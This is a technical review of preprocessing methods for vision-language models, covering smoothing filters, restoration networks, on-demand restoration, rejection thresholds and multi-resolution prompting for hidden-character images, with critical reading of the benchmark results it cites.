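Clean images are a different matter. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, trained and tested a classifier called VGG16 on six sets of images, first unfiltered and then after a 5 by 5 median filter:

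| Images | Unfiltered accuracy | Median-filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied photographs) | 59% | 55% |
| Natural Images (varied photographs) | 85% | 81.6% |
| CT scans of lungs | 70% | 69% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 70% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech 20 (photographs and graphics) | 36.6% | 39% |

The filter lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on both sets of varied photographs. The unchanged scores lower in the table are weak evidence that filtering is harmless. Yale Faces has only 165 pictures, and about 25 of them were used for testing. On COIL-20, a classifier can beat chance using only a blank corner of the background, because all the pictures come from one controlled setup. Erukude and colleagues were looking for such hidden clues. A median filter can destroy detail in the object without removing these clues, so the score may not drop.

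The classifier was also trained on filtered images, so it could adapt to them, whereas a vision-language model behind a preprocessing step cannot. We therefore can't tell from the classifier result whether a vision-language model would lose more or fewer than 4 points. It could lose more because filtered images are unfamiliar to it as well as less detailed, or fewer because it has seen far more images of every quality.

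*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing median, bilateral and Gaussian filters, though it tests a mean filter (an equal-weight average) instead of a Gaussian. Each filter was placed in front of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Salt-and-pepper noise at a level of 0.15 reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images to about 10%, the level of guessing. With a bilateral filter, that classifier performed about as well as the team's noise-resistant versions, which stayed above 80% up to a noise level of 0.3. A gain of some 70 points would justify filtering even if only a few images in a hundred were noisy.

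All three filters performed about equally well, which seems to contradict the pixel arithmetic, where the bilateral filter leaves specks in place. This is because Tsybina and colleagues had made every pixel in their digit images black or white, so neighbouring pixels either match exactly or differ by the maximum. A bilateral filter with a narrow brightness scale would change nothing on such an image, so their scale was presumably wide enough to make the filter act almost like ordinary blur. Handwritten digits also have thick strokes for their size, and there was no small print for the filters to erase. The result does not carry over to greyscale documents or photographs, nor to vision-language models, which noise harms far less.

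### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published test seems to compare Gaussian, median and bilateral filters at matched strength in front of one recent vision-language model, with scores on both clean and noisy images. Such a test would need relatively few resources, and most of its components already exist.

Filters with windows of the same size can have very different effects, so matching their strength takes some care. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applied a Gaussian filter and a median filter, both with 5 by 5 windows, to an image with salt-and-pepper noise. The Gaussian filter left an average error of 9.56 brightness steps, and the median filter left 0.15.

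A fairer standard is to set the filters so that they all change clean images by the same amount. The median filter comes only in whole window sizes, so the other filters have to be matched to it. A tester would apply a 3 by 3 median to a separate set of clean images and measure the average perceptual distance from the originals with LPIPS. The tester would then adjust the Gaussian filter's spatial scale and the bilateral filter's brightness scale until each gives the same average distance. Repeating this with a 5 by 5 median gives a second strength. Differences in accuracy would then depend on what each filter removes rather than how strongly it was set.

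All images should first be resized to the size the model will process. The benchmark from Saxena and colleagues supplies Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise at three strengths each, which makes 13 conditions with the clean images. Three filters at two strengths each, plus no filter, make seven settings, for 91 combinations.

The number of questions needed depends on the smallest loss of accuracy worth detecting. If a filter changes 8% of the answers and the true loss on clean images is 2 percentage points, a test needs about 1,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The whole experiment would then take about 146,000 answers per model, which is practical with a small open model.

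The questions should cover small print, thin chart lines and counts of small objects, as well as scenes that are still recognisable after heavy blurring, with a separate score for each group. Otherwise, a filter that erases decimal points could look harmless because most questions don't depend on them. The tester should also ask every question twice about the unfiltered image, to measure how many answers change without any filter, and once with no image.

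The results would give a break-even threshold for each filter and type of noise. Based on the pixel arithmetic, the median filter should have the lowest threshold for salt-and-pepper noise on large print. On small print, it may have no threshold and could lower accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

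## Restoration networks, always on and on demand

A smoothing filter applies the same formula to a receipt and to a street scene. A restoration network learns from examples what clean images usually look like, so it can keep a decimal point that a median filter would erase, but it can also add a stroke that was not in the original image.

### What the training target rewards

Researchers usually train such a network on pairs of images, each made up of a clean image and a copy damaged with simulated noise or blur. The network receives the damaged copy x and outputs an estimate f(x) of the clean image y. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce an error, most simply the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)² over all pixels and pairs.

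When a damaged image has more than one possible original, this error favours a compromise. Suppose a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, and 70% of the training images that look like it were 3s. The pixels that would close the loops of the 8 have a value of 200 (paper) in a 3 and 40 (ink) in an 8. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average,

0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 = 152,

a grey smear that matches neither digit. Its expected squared error is 5,376. A clean 3 would have an expected error of 7,680, even though it would be right seven times in ten.

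Other training methods reward output that looks natural, and diffusion models learn to draw one plausible image instead of an average. Both replace the smear with a crisp digit. If the network draws 3s and 8s as often as they occur, the digit is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Its sharp edges also hide the uncertainty, whereas the smear gives a vision-language model some evidence of it.

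Mean squared error also weights content by area. The usual quality score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), in decibels. A restored image with a PSNR of 30 dB has a mean squared error of about 65. If the network also makes a number wrong by erasing its decimal point, 2 × 2 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the error rises by about 2 and the PSNR falls by only 0.13 dB.

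### Eighteen denoisers and three losses

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* trains a denoiser for each of its 18 corruptions, using mean squared error. The design borrows from the "mixture of experts", in which a selector passes each input to a specialised network. The system includes a ResNet-50 image classifier, which presumably identifies the corruption so that the matching denoiser can run. Cleaning the image was part of the best setting for only two of five models.

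The training images measured 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph 2,000 pixels wide to that size reduces a three-pixel pen stroke to about a third of a pixel, so the denoisers could learn little about small print.

The paper also compares mean squared error with two "perceptual" losses, which pass the output and the clean image through another neural network and penalise differences between the resulting vectors. One uses LPIPS and the other uses the classifier VGG.

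| Training loss | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | BRISQUE, a score for visible distortion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 26.7 | 0.111 | 23.6 |
| LPIPS | 25.4 | 0.090 | 20.8 |
| VGG | 25.9 | 0.090 | 26.3 |

No loss was best on all three measures. These cover only how an image looks or how closely it matches the original, so they can't show which version would lead a vision-language model to the most accurate answers.

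Some corruptions were much harder to undo than others. Three denoiser designs had nearly the same PSNR on Gaussian noise, between 29.4 and 30.1, but ranged from 17.3 to 24.9 on fog. None of the three did well on elastic distortion, probably because a network can't determine exactly how far each region has moved, so it averages over several positions and blurs the edges.

*Transfer CLIP for Generalizable Image Denoising* (Cheng, 2024) points out that trained denoisers excel on noise that resembles their training noise, but that other noise remains a significant challenge. A selector with 18 specialists has no good choice for damage that none of them handles. It would also need a way to recognise a clean image and leave it unchanged.

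Even a perfect selector could not make every question answerable. When both the image and the wording were corrupted, people answered only about 80% of the paper's questions correctly, and the corruption had probably made some of the rest unanswerable.

### NAFNet and DiffBIR in front of four models

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of ready-made restoration networks. They damaged the images in five benchmarks with Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog, restored them, and asked four small open models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and VLM-R1) the benchmark questions.

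Xing and colleagues used two kinds of restorer. The first estimates the clean image directly, and includes NAFNet, a lightweight network for noise and blur, and MWFormer, for snow and fog. The second uses diffusion models. They applied DiffBIR, which removes the damage and then regenerates detail with a diffusion model, to noise, and used SUPIR and DA-CLIP for blur and weather.

The clearest results are for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 77.9% of them correctly with the original images.

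| Damage | Not restored | Direct restoration | Diffusion-based restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.5% | 69.3% (NAFNet) | 38.3% (DiffBIR) |
| Motion blur | 61.4% | 70.3% (NAFNet) | 38.3% (SUPIR) |
| Defocus blur | 54.2% | 53.9% (NAFNet) | 40.4% (SUPIR) |
| Snow | 64.6% | 65.4% (MWFormer) | 49.0% (DA-CLIP) |
| Fog | 73.7% | 73.6% (MWFormer) | 51.8% (DA-CLIP) |

NAFNet recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to motion blur, just under a third of the accuracy lost to noise, and none of the accuracy lost to defocus blur. These results fit its training data, which did not include defocus blur. The deblurring version was trained on GoPro, a collection of moving scenes with motion blur, and the denoising version on noisy smartphone photographs.

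NAFNet also helped the two LLaVA models on motion blur, by 2.4 and 4.2 points, but using it to remove noise lowered each model's score by 0.4 points. LLaVA-1.5 had lost only 1.7 points to the noise, so there was little to recover, but LLaVA-1.6 had lost 4.7 and still didn't benefit.

Xing and colleagues do not report how the restorers affect scores on clean images, which is needed to apply the break-even rule. If NAFNet lowered Qwen's score on clean photographs by 2 points, running it on every image would raise the average score when more than about 18% of the images had motion blur, or more than about 35% had this kind of noise.

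DiffBIR did more harm than the noise it removed. Noise had lowered Qwen's score by 12.4 points, and DiffBIR lowered it by another 27.2. It also lowered the LLaVA models' scores by 6.2 and 14.8 points. A diffusion model that regenerates detail may redraw small letters as shapes that only look like letters. Kim and colleagues also found this with general restorers on photographs of text.

The loss may have a second cause. Qwen scored 38.28% after DiffBIR had removed noise and 38.29% after SUPIR had removed motion blur. Two different networks repairing different damage would not normally lead to such similar scores. If both pipelines shrank the images first, for example, that could account for part of the loss.

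Several other columns contain clear faults. Qwen and VLM-R1 scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions with images after every restorer, although guessing would score higher. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, after direct restoration of all five kinds of damage, and exactly 33.1% after diffusion-based restoration of all five. Perhaps the restored images never reached the model. These columns are not reliable evidence about restoration, and their faults cast some doubt on the results for MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures, where restoring foggy images lowered Qwen's score from 61.6% to 48.8%.

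Xing and colleagues conclude that restorers are designed to produce images people find pleasing and miss the features that models need. The TextVQA scores support a narrower conclusion, that a restorer trained on the right kind of damage can help considerably, while one that regenerates detail is dangerous for text.

### When damaged images scored higher

The "paradox" in the paper's title is that some scores rose when the images got worse. LLaVA-1.5 answered 23.3% of the MathVista questions correctly with the original images and between 24.1% and 24.8% with damaged ones, an average gain of 1.1 points. LLaVA-1.6 gained 4.2 points from fog and 3.3 from noise, but lost about a point with either type of blur.

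Chance could explain the smaller gains. The usual MathVista test set has 1,000 questions, so 1.1 points is 11 questions, and results on the five damaged versions are not independent because they use the same questions. Chance is less likely to explain the gain from fog. If fog had changed 200 answers with no tendency to improve them, a net gain of 42 would be about three standard deviations from zero. But LLaVA-1.6 got fewer than a third of the questions right, so a change in its guessing could matter as much as an improvement in how it processes the images.

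The effect nearly disappears in the stronger models. Four kinds of damage lowered Qwen's MathVista score from 61.6% to between 52.9% and 57.5%, while fog left it unchanged.

Results for a further model, Phi-3-Vision, show how much depends on the question. Motion blur cut its score on questions about charts and other figures from 57.6% to 27.9%, while its score on geometry problems rose from 41.8% to 43.8%. That rise matches a change from 87 to 91 correct answers out of 208. A geometry problem often states the lengths and angles in words, so the model may hardly need the diagram. (Phi-3-Vision's scores with fog equal its original scores in every category, so the fog was probably never applied.)

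Xing and colleagues suggest that damaging an image makes a model concentrate on the relevant parts. They measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5's answer drew on each region, then divided this by the same measure when the model was simply asked to describe the image. The entropy of the resulting map is low when a few regions receive most of the attention. On ScienceQA, it generally fell as the damage increased.

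But attention can be concentrated in the wrong place. Snow and fog lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ScienceQA questions with images by 1.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. A better test would check whether the concentration of attention increased more for questions whose answers changed from wrong to right than for those whose answers changed from right to wrong.

The other evidence is a single example. Xing and colleagues used the "logit lens", which translates a model's internal vectors into words, on a picture of a germinating plant. One image token translated to "plants" with noise added and to an irrelevant word without it. A result for one token in one picture cannot explain a change in accuracy over a benchmark.

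### A filter that adjusts itself to each question

If the best sharpness varies between questions, a preprocessor could adjust it each time. Xing and colleagues built one called VQ-TTT, which replaces the image v with

v′ = (1 + b)v − b(v ∗ K),

where v ∗ K is the image after a Gaussian blur. A positive b sharpens the image and a negative b blurs it. For the faint pencil line of value 180, which a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter raises to 190, b = 0.5 gives 175 and b = −0.5 gives 185.

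VQ-TTT learns b and the blur width while the model is in use, and adjusts about 100,000 added parameters in the first two layers of the vision encoder. Unlike plain preprocessing, it therefore needs access to the model's internals.

No correct answer is available at that point, so VQ-TTT minimises the entropy of the model's answer. This makes the model more confident, which helps only if confident answers tend to be right. Suppose the model gives the reading "3" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%. Moving to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, but so does moving to 10% and 90%.

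The gains were small. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 28.7% to 31.4% on MMMU, from 23.3% to 24.4% on MathVista and from 58.2% to 58.7% on TextVQA. LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1 points on the same benchmarks. The paper claims improvements of up to 4.5% and 8.6%, but the largest accuracy gain in its results is 2.7 points, and the only 8.6 is a fall in one of the scores on MME, a test of perception and reasoning.

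The starting scores match those on undamaged images, so these results do not show whether VQ-TTT can make up for noise or blur. A fixed, mild sharpening filter would have been a useful comparison.

### A model that can call for restoration

In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose whether to restore an image. They started from Bagel, a 7-billion-parameter model that can generate images and answer questions about them. When CLEAR writes a special marker in its reasoning, it runs 30 denoising steps, adds the resulting vectors to its input and continues. This directly tests restoration on demand, although it is not strictly preprocessing because the team retrained the model.

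The first stage of training taught the model when to restore an image. Hao and colleagues damaged images with 16 types of corruption at three strengths and asked Bagel a question about each. Questions that Bagel got right became examples of answering directly, and those it got wrong became examples of restoring first. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for about 24,900 examples, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

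GPT-4.1 was given the clean image and the correct answer when it wrote the training examples. For examples with restoration, it was instructed to confirm that the damage was gone. The model trained on these examples therefore learned from thousands of successful restorations and none that left the image unreadable, so its statement that a restored image is now clear is poor evidence that it is.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training favours those with the higher reward:

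reward = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.10 × format + 0.15 × decision.

The decision score is 1 if the model restores the image and answers correctly, −1 if it answers directly and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues designed it to encourage restoration where it would help. But for correctly formatted answers that are simply right or wrong, the totals are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
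| Restored first | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Answered directly | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Restoring adds 0.15 to the reward in either column. If the chance of a right answer is r with restoration and s without it, the expected reward is 0.9r + 0.10 with restoration and 0.9s − 0.05 without it. Restoring therefore has the higher expected reward whenever r > s − 1/6, even if it lowers the chance of a right answer by as much as 16 percentage points.

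In practice, the model was much more selective, restoring 5.2% of mildly damaged images, 12.2% of moderately damaged ones and 36.4% of severely damaged ones. This selectivity probably comes from the first stage, which tied restoration to questions that Bagel had failed.

These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Model | Clean images | Severely damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 |
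| CLEAR, first stage only | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| CLEAR, both stages | 70.3 | 65.0 |

CLEAR gained 5.4 points on damaged images but also 3.4 on clean ones, so most of the improvement may come from the extra training in general. To isolate the effect of restoration, Hao and colleagues replaced the restored vectors with vectors from the damaged image and left everything else unchanged. The score on severely damaged images fell from 65.0 to 62.1. Restoration seems to add 2 or 3 points overall, and more on the roughly one third of images where the model used it.

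The gains also differed by type of damage. They were largest for motion blur (7.2 points), lens blur (6.7) and Gaussian noise (6.4). For graffiti painted over the image, the gain was 3.6 points, hardly more than on clean images. CLEAR was trained on the same 16 types of damage, so its gains on other types could be smaller.

CLEAR also suggests that training the restoration process to support correct answers helps slightly. In the first stage, the process learned to approximate the clean image by minimising squared error. The second stage dropped this target and used only a reward that depends mainly on correct answers. The score on severely damaged images was 63.5 when the reward trained only the text generation and 65.0 when it also trained the restoration.

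The restored images also scored better on three measures of visual quality, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that visual quality and usefulness go together. But these measures don't compare the restored image with the original, so an image with a sharp but wrong digit could score as well as one with the right digit.

An ordinary restoration network came fairly close to CLEAR on R-Bench-Dis, a separate benchmark of damaged images. Bagel scored 61.6 alone, 65.1 with an external restorer (apparently NAFNet) in front of it, and 67.1 after CLEAR's training. The external restorer produced over 60% of CLEAR's gain without any change to Bagel. CLEAR's score also includes the general benefit of its extra training. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same training and used an external restorer, which Hao and colleagues did not test.

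The clearest advantage of restoring on demand is the time saved. Each restoration took 5.2 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor. Running the six benchmarks took about two hours with mild damage and just over three and a half with severe damage.

Other researchers repair a model's internal vectors instead of restoring the image. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* reports that its retraining method raised the scores of two model designs on all 11 of its benchmarks under severe noise, blur, weather and digital damage. One of the designs gained between 1.7 and 2.4 points on a test of reading text. The score on MME improved on damaged images but fell slightly on clean ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues, in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, leave the vision encoder's weights alone and add small trained modules between its layers.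 They warn that moving a damaged image's vectors closer to the clean ones can still leave them unlike anything the language model has learned to read, much as a blend of a 3 and an 8 is close to both digits but is neither. Both methods avoid the delay of a separate restorer, but a customer who can only upload images to a closed service cannot use them.

### Restore, answer or reject

A customer of a closed service can still put a damage detector in front of an ordinary restorer, so that most clean images pass through untouched. Suppose the detector flags a share t of the perturbed images and a share f of the clean ones. With L and G as in the break-even rule, and assuming that flagged images are typical of their kind, the change in overall accuracy is

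ptG − (1 − p)fL,

which is positive when p > fL / (fL + tG). With L = 2 and G = 8, a detector that catches 90% of the perturbed images and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones lowers the threshold from 20% to 0.2 / 7.4, or 2.7%. If 100 images in a batch of 1,000 are perturbed, the net loss of 10 correct answers becomes a net gain of about 5.

It is hard to find a detector that flags the images on which restoration helps. Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty for vision-language models. A quality score also does not depend on the question, whereas CLEAR can answer "How many people are there?" from a noisy photograph without restoring it, then restore the same photograph if asked about the writing on a sign.

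Some images are too damaged to repair reliably, and a detector can reject those instead of restoring them. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) propose this for charts in *Losing the Plot*. They damaged 100 charts in ten ways at two strengths and scored the images with ARNIQA, a network that rates image quality without needing the original. Scores were consistently lower for charts with minor damage than for the originals, and lower still for those with major damage. The researchers suggest rejecting charts that score below a threshold, but did not test how well this would work.

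Their accuracy results show what such a filter would have to do. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 for images with major damage. The numbers in brackets count the cases in which the model mentioned poor quality or asked for a better image.

| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
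| Gaussian noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |

These models are now old, but their results show why a model's own warnings are not enough. With Gaussian blur, GPT-4o gave 55 wrong answers and reported a quality problem 16 times, so at least 39 errors came without a warning. With Gaussian noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, none of the three models reported a quality problem on the heavily damaged charts.

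Whether rejecting a chart makes sense depends on the harm of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and a rejection counts as 0, answering pays when the chance a of being right satisfies a > c(1 − a), or

a > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the accuracy threshold for answering is 50%. Under heavy motion blur, charts should then be rejected for Claude Sonnet 4, which got 45% right, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 77% right on the same images. If an error does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%. Gemini should still answer from compressed charts, but GPT-4o should not answer even from clean ones, so a single cut-off on a quality score cannot suit both models.

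Restoring an image is better than rejecting it only if restoration raises the chance of a right answer above the same threshold. For the blurred digit that is a 3 in 70% of cases, even the best guess from a crisp restoration is right only 70% of the time, which is too low when an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Similarly, a restorer can draw the blurred top of a chart bar with a clean edge at a plausible height, but if the blur has removed the difference between 40 and 45, only the original file or a better scan can supply it. Rejecting the image gives the sender a reason to look for one.

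## Showing the model several resolutions

A filter or restorer that replaces the image can destroy a detail needed to answer the question. Multi-resolution prompting avoids this by giving the model the original and copies at other sizes or blur levels, so it can use whichever version shows the answer best.

A program makes smaller copies of the image, for instance at half and quarter size. It can put them all in one prompt, with a sentence explaining that they show the same picture, and get a single answer. It can also make a separate call for each copy and combine the answers by some rule. Separate calls repeat the question and produce a full answer each time, but they reveal when the copies lead to different answers.

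Small copies are cheap. These are the costs on Claude's standard setting for the example photograph, which arrives at 1269 by 952 pixels:

| Images sent | Image tokens |
|---|---|
| The photograph alone | 1,564 |
| With copies at half and quarter size | 2,063 |
| With three blurred copies at full size | 6,256 |

Halving an image's width and height cuts its tokens to about a quarter, so the two smaller copies together add less than a third to the original's token count. A blurred copy contains less detail but uses as many tokens as the original unless the program also shrinks it.

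### Letters made of texture

The clearest use is for pictures with a hidden word, which people read by squinting or stepping back. Image generators can make these pictures by arranging the light and dark parts of a landscape to follow the shapes of letters.

Suppose a picture made of black and white pixels hides a letter with strokes 100 pixels wide. Half the pixels inside the strokes are black, compared with 40% of those outside. A window of 3 by 3 pixels contains 4.5 black pixels on average inside a stroke and 3.6 outside, but either count typically varies by about 1.5 by chance, which is too much to distinguish the two. A window of 30 by 30 contains 450 black pixels on average inside a stroke and 360 outside, and these counts vary by only about 15. Averaging over the larger window makes the strokes clearly darker than their surroundings.

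Small print is the reverse case, because the wanted content is fine detail. A Gaussian blur with σ = 10 leaves about 93% of the contrast of strokes 83 pixels wide with equal gaps, but practically none of the contrast of print with strokes two pixels wide. Blurring an image enough to reveal a hidden word in large letters would therefore make a small caption below it unreadable.

Shrinking the image can reveal the word too, because going from 1,024 to 64 pixels across usually averages each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one. It can also expose the model to text that a person does not see at full size.

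### SMSP and the IlluChar images

*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IlluChar, a dataset for measuring how badly models do on such images. Its 3,613 images, each 1000 by 1000 pixels, contain hidden digits, English letters and Chinese characters. Some backgrounds are generated scenes, such as a winter valley, and others are patterns of stripes, dots, noise or tiny symbols. Large characters measure at least 600 pixels, medium ones 200 to 500 and small ones at most 150.

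Ten people read about 99% of the images correctly when they had unlimited time, and all ten squinted or moved back from the screen. When each image appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%.

The team attributes the problem to "high-frequency attention bias", meaning that fine background texture draws a model's attention away from the coarse character. They took the regions with the top 20% of attention scores in CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, and measured what share of this area fell on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for plain characters and 59.6% for hidden ones. Filtering out fine texture raised the share for hidden characters to 73.7%, and the team's full method raised it to 88.3%.

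This fits the diagnosis but doesn't establish the cause. Removing the texture also makes the character easier to see, so attention would probably move towards it whatever had caused the original failure. Part of the final rise may come from the blank border the method adds, which contains nothing to attend to.

SMSP (Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception) makes three copies of each image. For each copy, it uses a Fourier transform to remove spatial frequencies above a set limit, shrinks the result and pastes it onto the centre of a white canvas of the original size. The model receives the original and all three copies in one prompt.

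For an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels, the strongest copy keeps only waves that repeat at most 6 times across the image. The limit is about 12 for the middle copy and 25 for the mildest. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original and just one copy, the best choice depended on the size of the hidden characters:

| Sent with the original | Picture shrunk to | Narrowest strokes kept | Large | Medium | Small |
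|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong copy | 100 pixels | about 83 pixels | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| Middle copy | 200 pixels | about 41 pixels | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Mild copy | 400 pixels | 20 pixels | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three | | | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

The stroke widths refer to the original image and assume equal gaps. After shrinking, the narrowest surviving strokes are about eight pixels wide in every copy. Shrinking without the filter lowered accuracy on large characters to 31.8%, probably because medium-sized texture survived.

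All six models in the main test improved a great deal:

| Model | Patterns, original only | Patterns, SMSP | Scenes, original only | Scenes, SMSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% | 87.3% | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0% | 88.6% | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.5% | 83.5% | 4.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 62.9% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
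| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 58.6% | 3.5% | 41.9% |

Across both kinds of background, the extra copies raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 13.0% to 84.0%. Without them, a model nearly thirty times its size scored hardly higher than 13.0%. Telling the models to imagine squinting made almost no difference. Training the 4-billion-parameter version on 2,500 of the illusions raised its score on the remaining ones from 11.6% to 22.9%, while SMSP raised it to 77.9% with no training.

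A further experiment compares many other kinds of preprocessing on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | Plain characters | Hidden in patterns | Hidden in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| OCR-style cleanup | 90.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| Learned preprocessor | 97.0% | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Median filter | 89.7% | 32.0% | 31.0% |
| Bilateral filter | 95.8% | 38.5% | 25.2% |
| Gaussian filter | 96.7% | 59.4% | 24.7% |
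| Image pyramid | 96.9% | 61.1% | 30.2% |
| Multi-resolution prompting | 95.9% | 59.0% | 32.2% |
| SMSP | 97.3% | 87.3% | 77.2% |

OCR-style cleanup probably did badly on patterns because sharpening and thresholding strengthen the texture that hides the character. The ranking of the three smoothing filters means little because Tu and colleagues don't give the filters' window sizes or strengths. They also chose SMSP's limits by searching on IlluChar's largest and smallest characters, so some of SMSP's lead may come from better tuning.

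Another baseline, a fixed sequence of Gaussian blurs followed by sharpening, shows how much blur strength matters. It scored 81.9% on medium characters hidden in scenes, close to SMSP's 83.7%, but 26.0% on large ones, where SMSP scored 74.0%.

SMSP's settings did carry over to other pictures. Accuracy on hidden animals rose from 34.0% to 97.5%. On hateful words and symbols, it rose from 4.3% to 71.0%, although GPT-5.2 reached only 27.0%.

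Every question in the main test stated that the image contained a hidden character, and every image did contain one. The scores therefore don't measure how often the extra copies would lead a model to report writing that isn't there. Operators of a moderation system would need to know that before using the method on ordinary photographs.

The published running time for SMSP also needs correcting. One image with its question uses 1,023 input tokens, and each further image adds 963 because SMSP pads every copy back to full size. The default of one original and three copies should therefore use 3,912 tokens. The paper's table lists that figure under four copies, with a time of 1.77 seconds, but the paper gives 1.43 seconds for the default. If the table counts images instead of copies, SMSP takes about 64% longer than the 1.08 seconds needed for a single image, not 32% longer as the paper implies.

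### Shrinking the image and nothing else

An earlier study, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), reported even better results from a much simpler method. It introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects such as faces and animals. Eleven models recognised between 0 and 5.4% of either kind at full size. The researchers then shrank each image to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked the models again.

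Accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%. The abstract's figure is "over 99%", but the individual scores average about 97% for text and 98% for objects. Even LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0% to 91% for text and 98% for objects. A 64 by 64 pixel image would use only nine tokens on Claude.

The scoring may have been generous, because when a model failed, the protocol allowed a follow-up question that named the answer, such as whether a particular word was in the image. No score on full-size images exceeded 10.7%, even with such hints, so they can't explain the gain alone. But Li, Cai and Wang don't report how many of the successes on small images needed a hint, or how often a model would have agreed that a word was there when it wasn't. They also chose the range of sizes from tests on a single picture, which hid the words "New York". They did not test ordinary questions on shrunken images.

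They attribute the improvement to less redundancy among image tokens, but the removal of texture explains it more simply. Large images produced about 1,000 nearly identical tokens and small ones about 10, but a small image has few tokens of any kind. With blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, a square image 1,024 pixels wide needs 1,369 tokens and one 128 pixels wide needs 25. The number of tokens is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, because LLaVA-1.5 also improved, and it computes 576 tokens whatever the size of the image.

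Shrinking failed in an independent test on a smaller model. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, reduced the HC-Bench images to 64 pixels on the longer side and gave them to Qwen2-VL-2B, which got 2.7% right, compared with 17.0% at full size. They suggest that images this small give the model too little information. In the original study, the 7-billion-parameter version scored at least 96% on shrunken images but under 4% on full-size ones, so the two tests probably differed in more than model size. It is worth trying several sizes on the model in question before using this method.

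### When the source is already small

Shrinking an image removes detail, which is harmless only if the question doesn't need that detail. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy depends on image size across ordinary tasks. The researchers took 1,200 questions about large, sharp images and reduced each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side.

Between the smallest and the largest size, the fitted trend rises by only about 2 percentage points for questions about a picture's general content and by about 46 points for reading text. The models, which include GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, are no longer current, but the difference is large enough that it probably holds for newer ones.

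Res-Bench scores robustness to resolution in three ways. Spearman's correlation compares the ranking of the 12 sizes with the ranking of the 12 accuracies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of size i and n is 12. It equals 1 if accuracy rises at every step. The "absolute continuous error" adds up the changes between neighbouring sizes, and the "relative" version divides that sum by the average accuracy:

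ACE = Σ |Accᵢ₊₁ − Accᵢ|, RCE = ACE / average accuracy.

ACE counts improvements as errors, even though a lower score is supposed to mean a more robust model. MiniCPM-o-2.6's accuracy rises from 36.3% at the smallest size to 58.5% at the largest and never falls, so its ACE of 0.222 consists entirely of gains. mPLUG-Owl3 has the lowest ACE, 0.109, but it was also the least accurate model, and Li, Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that its low score reflects true robustness. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest ACE, 0.299, yet its drops in accuracy from one size to the next total just 3.1 points. Anyone choosing between models would learn more from each model's accuracy at the image sizes they expect.

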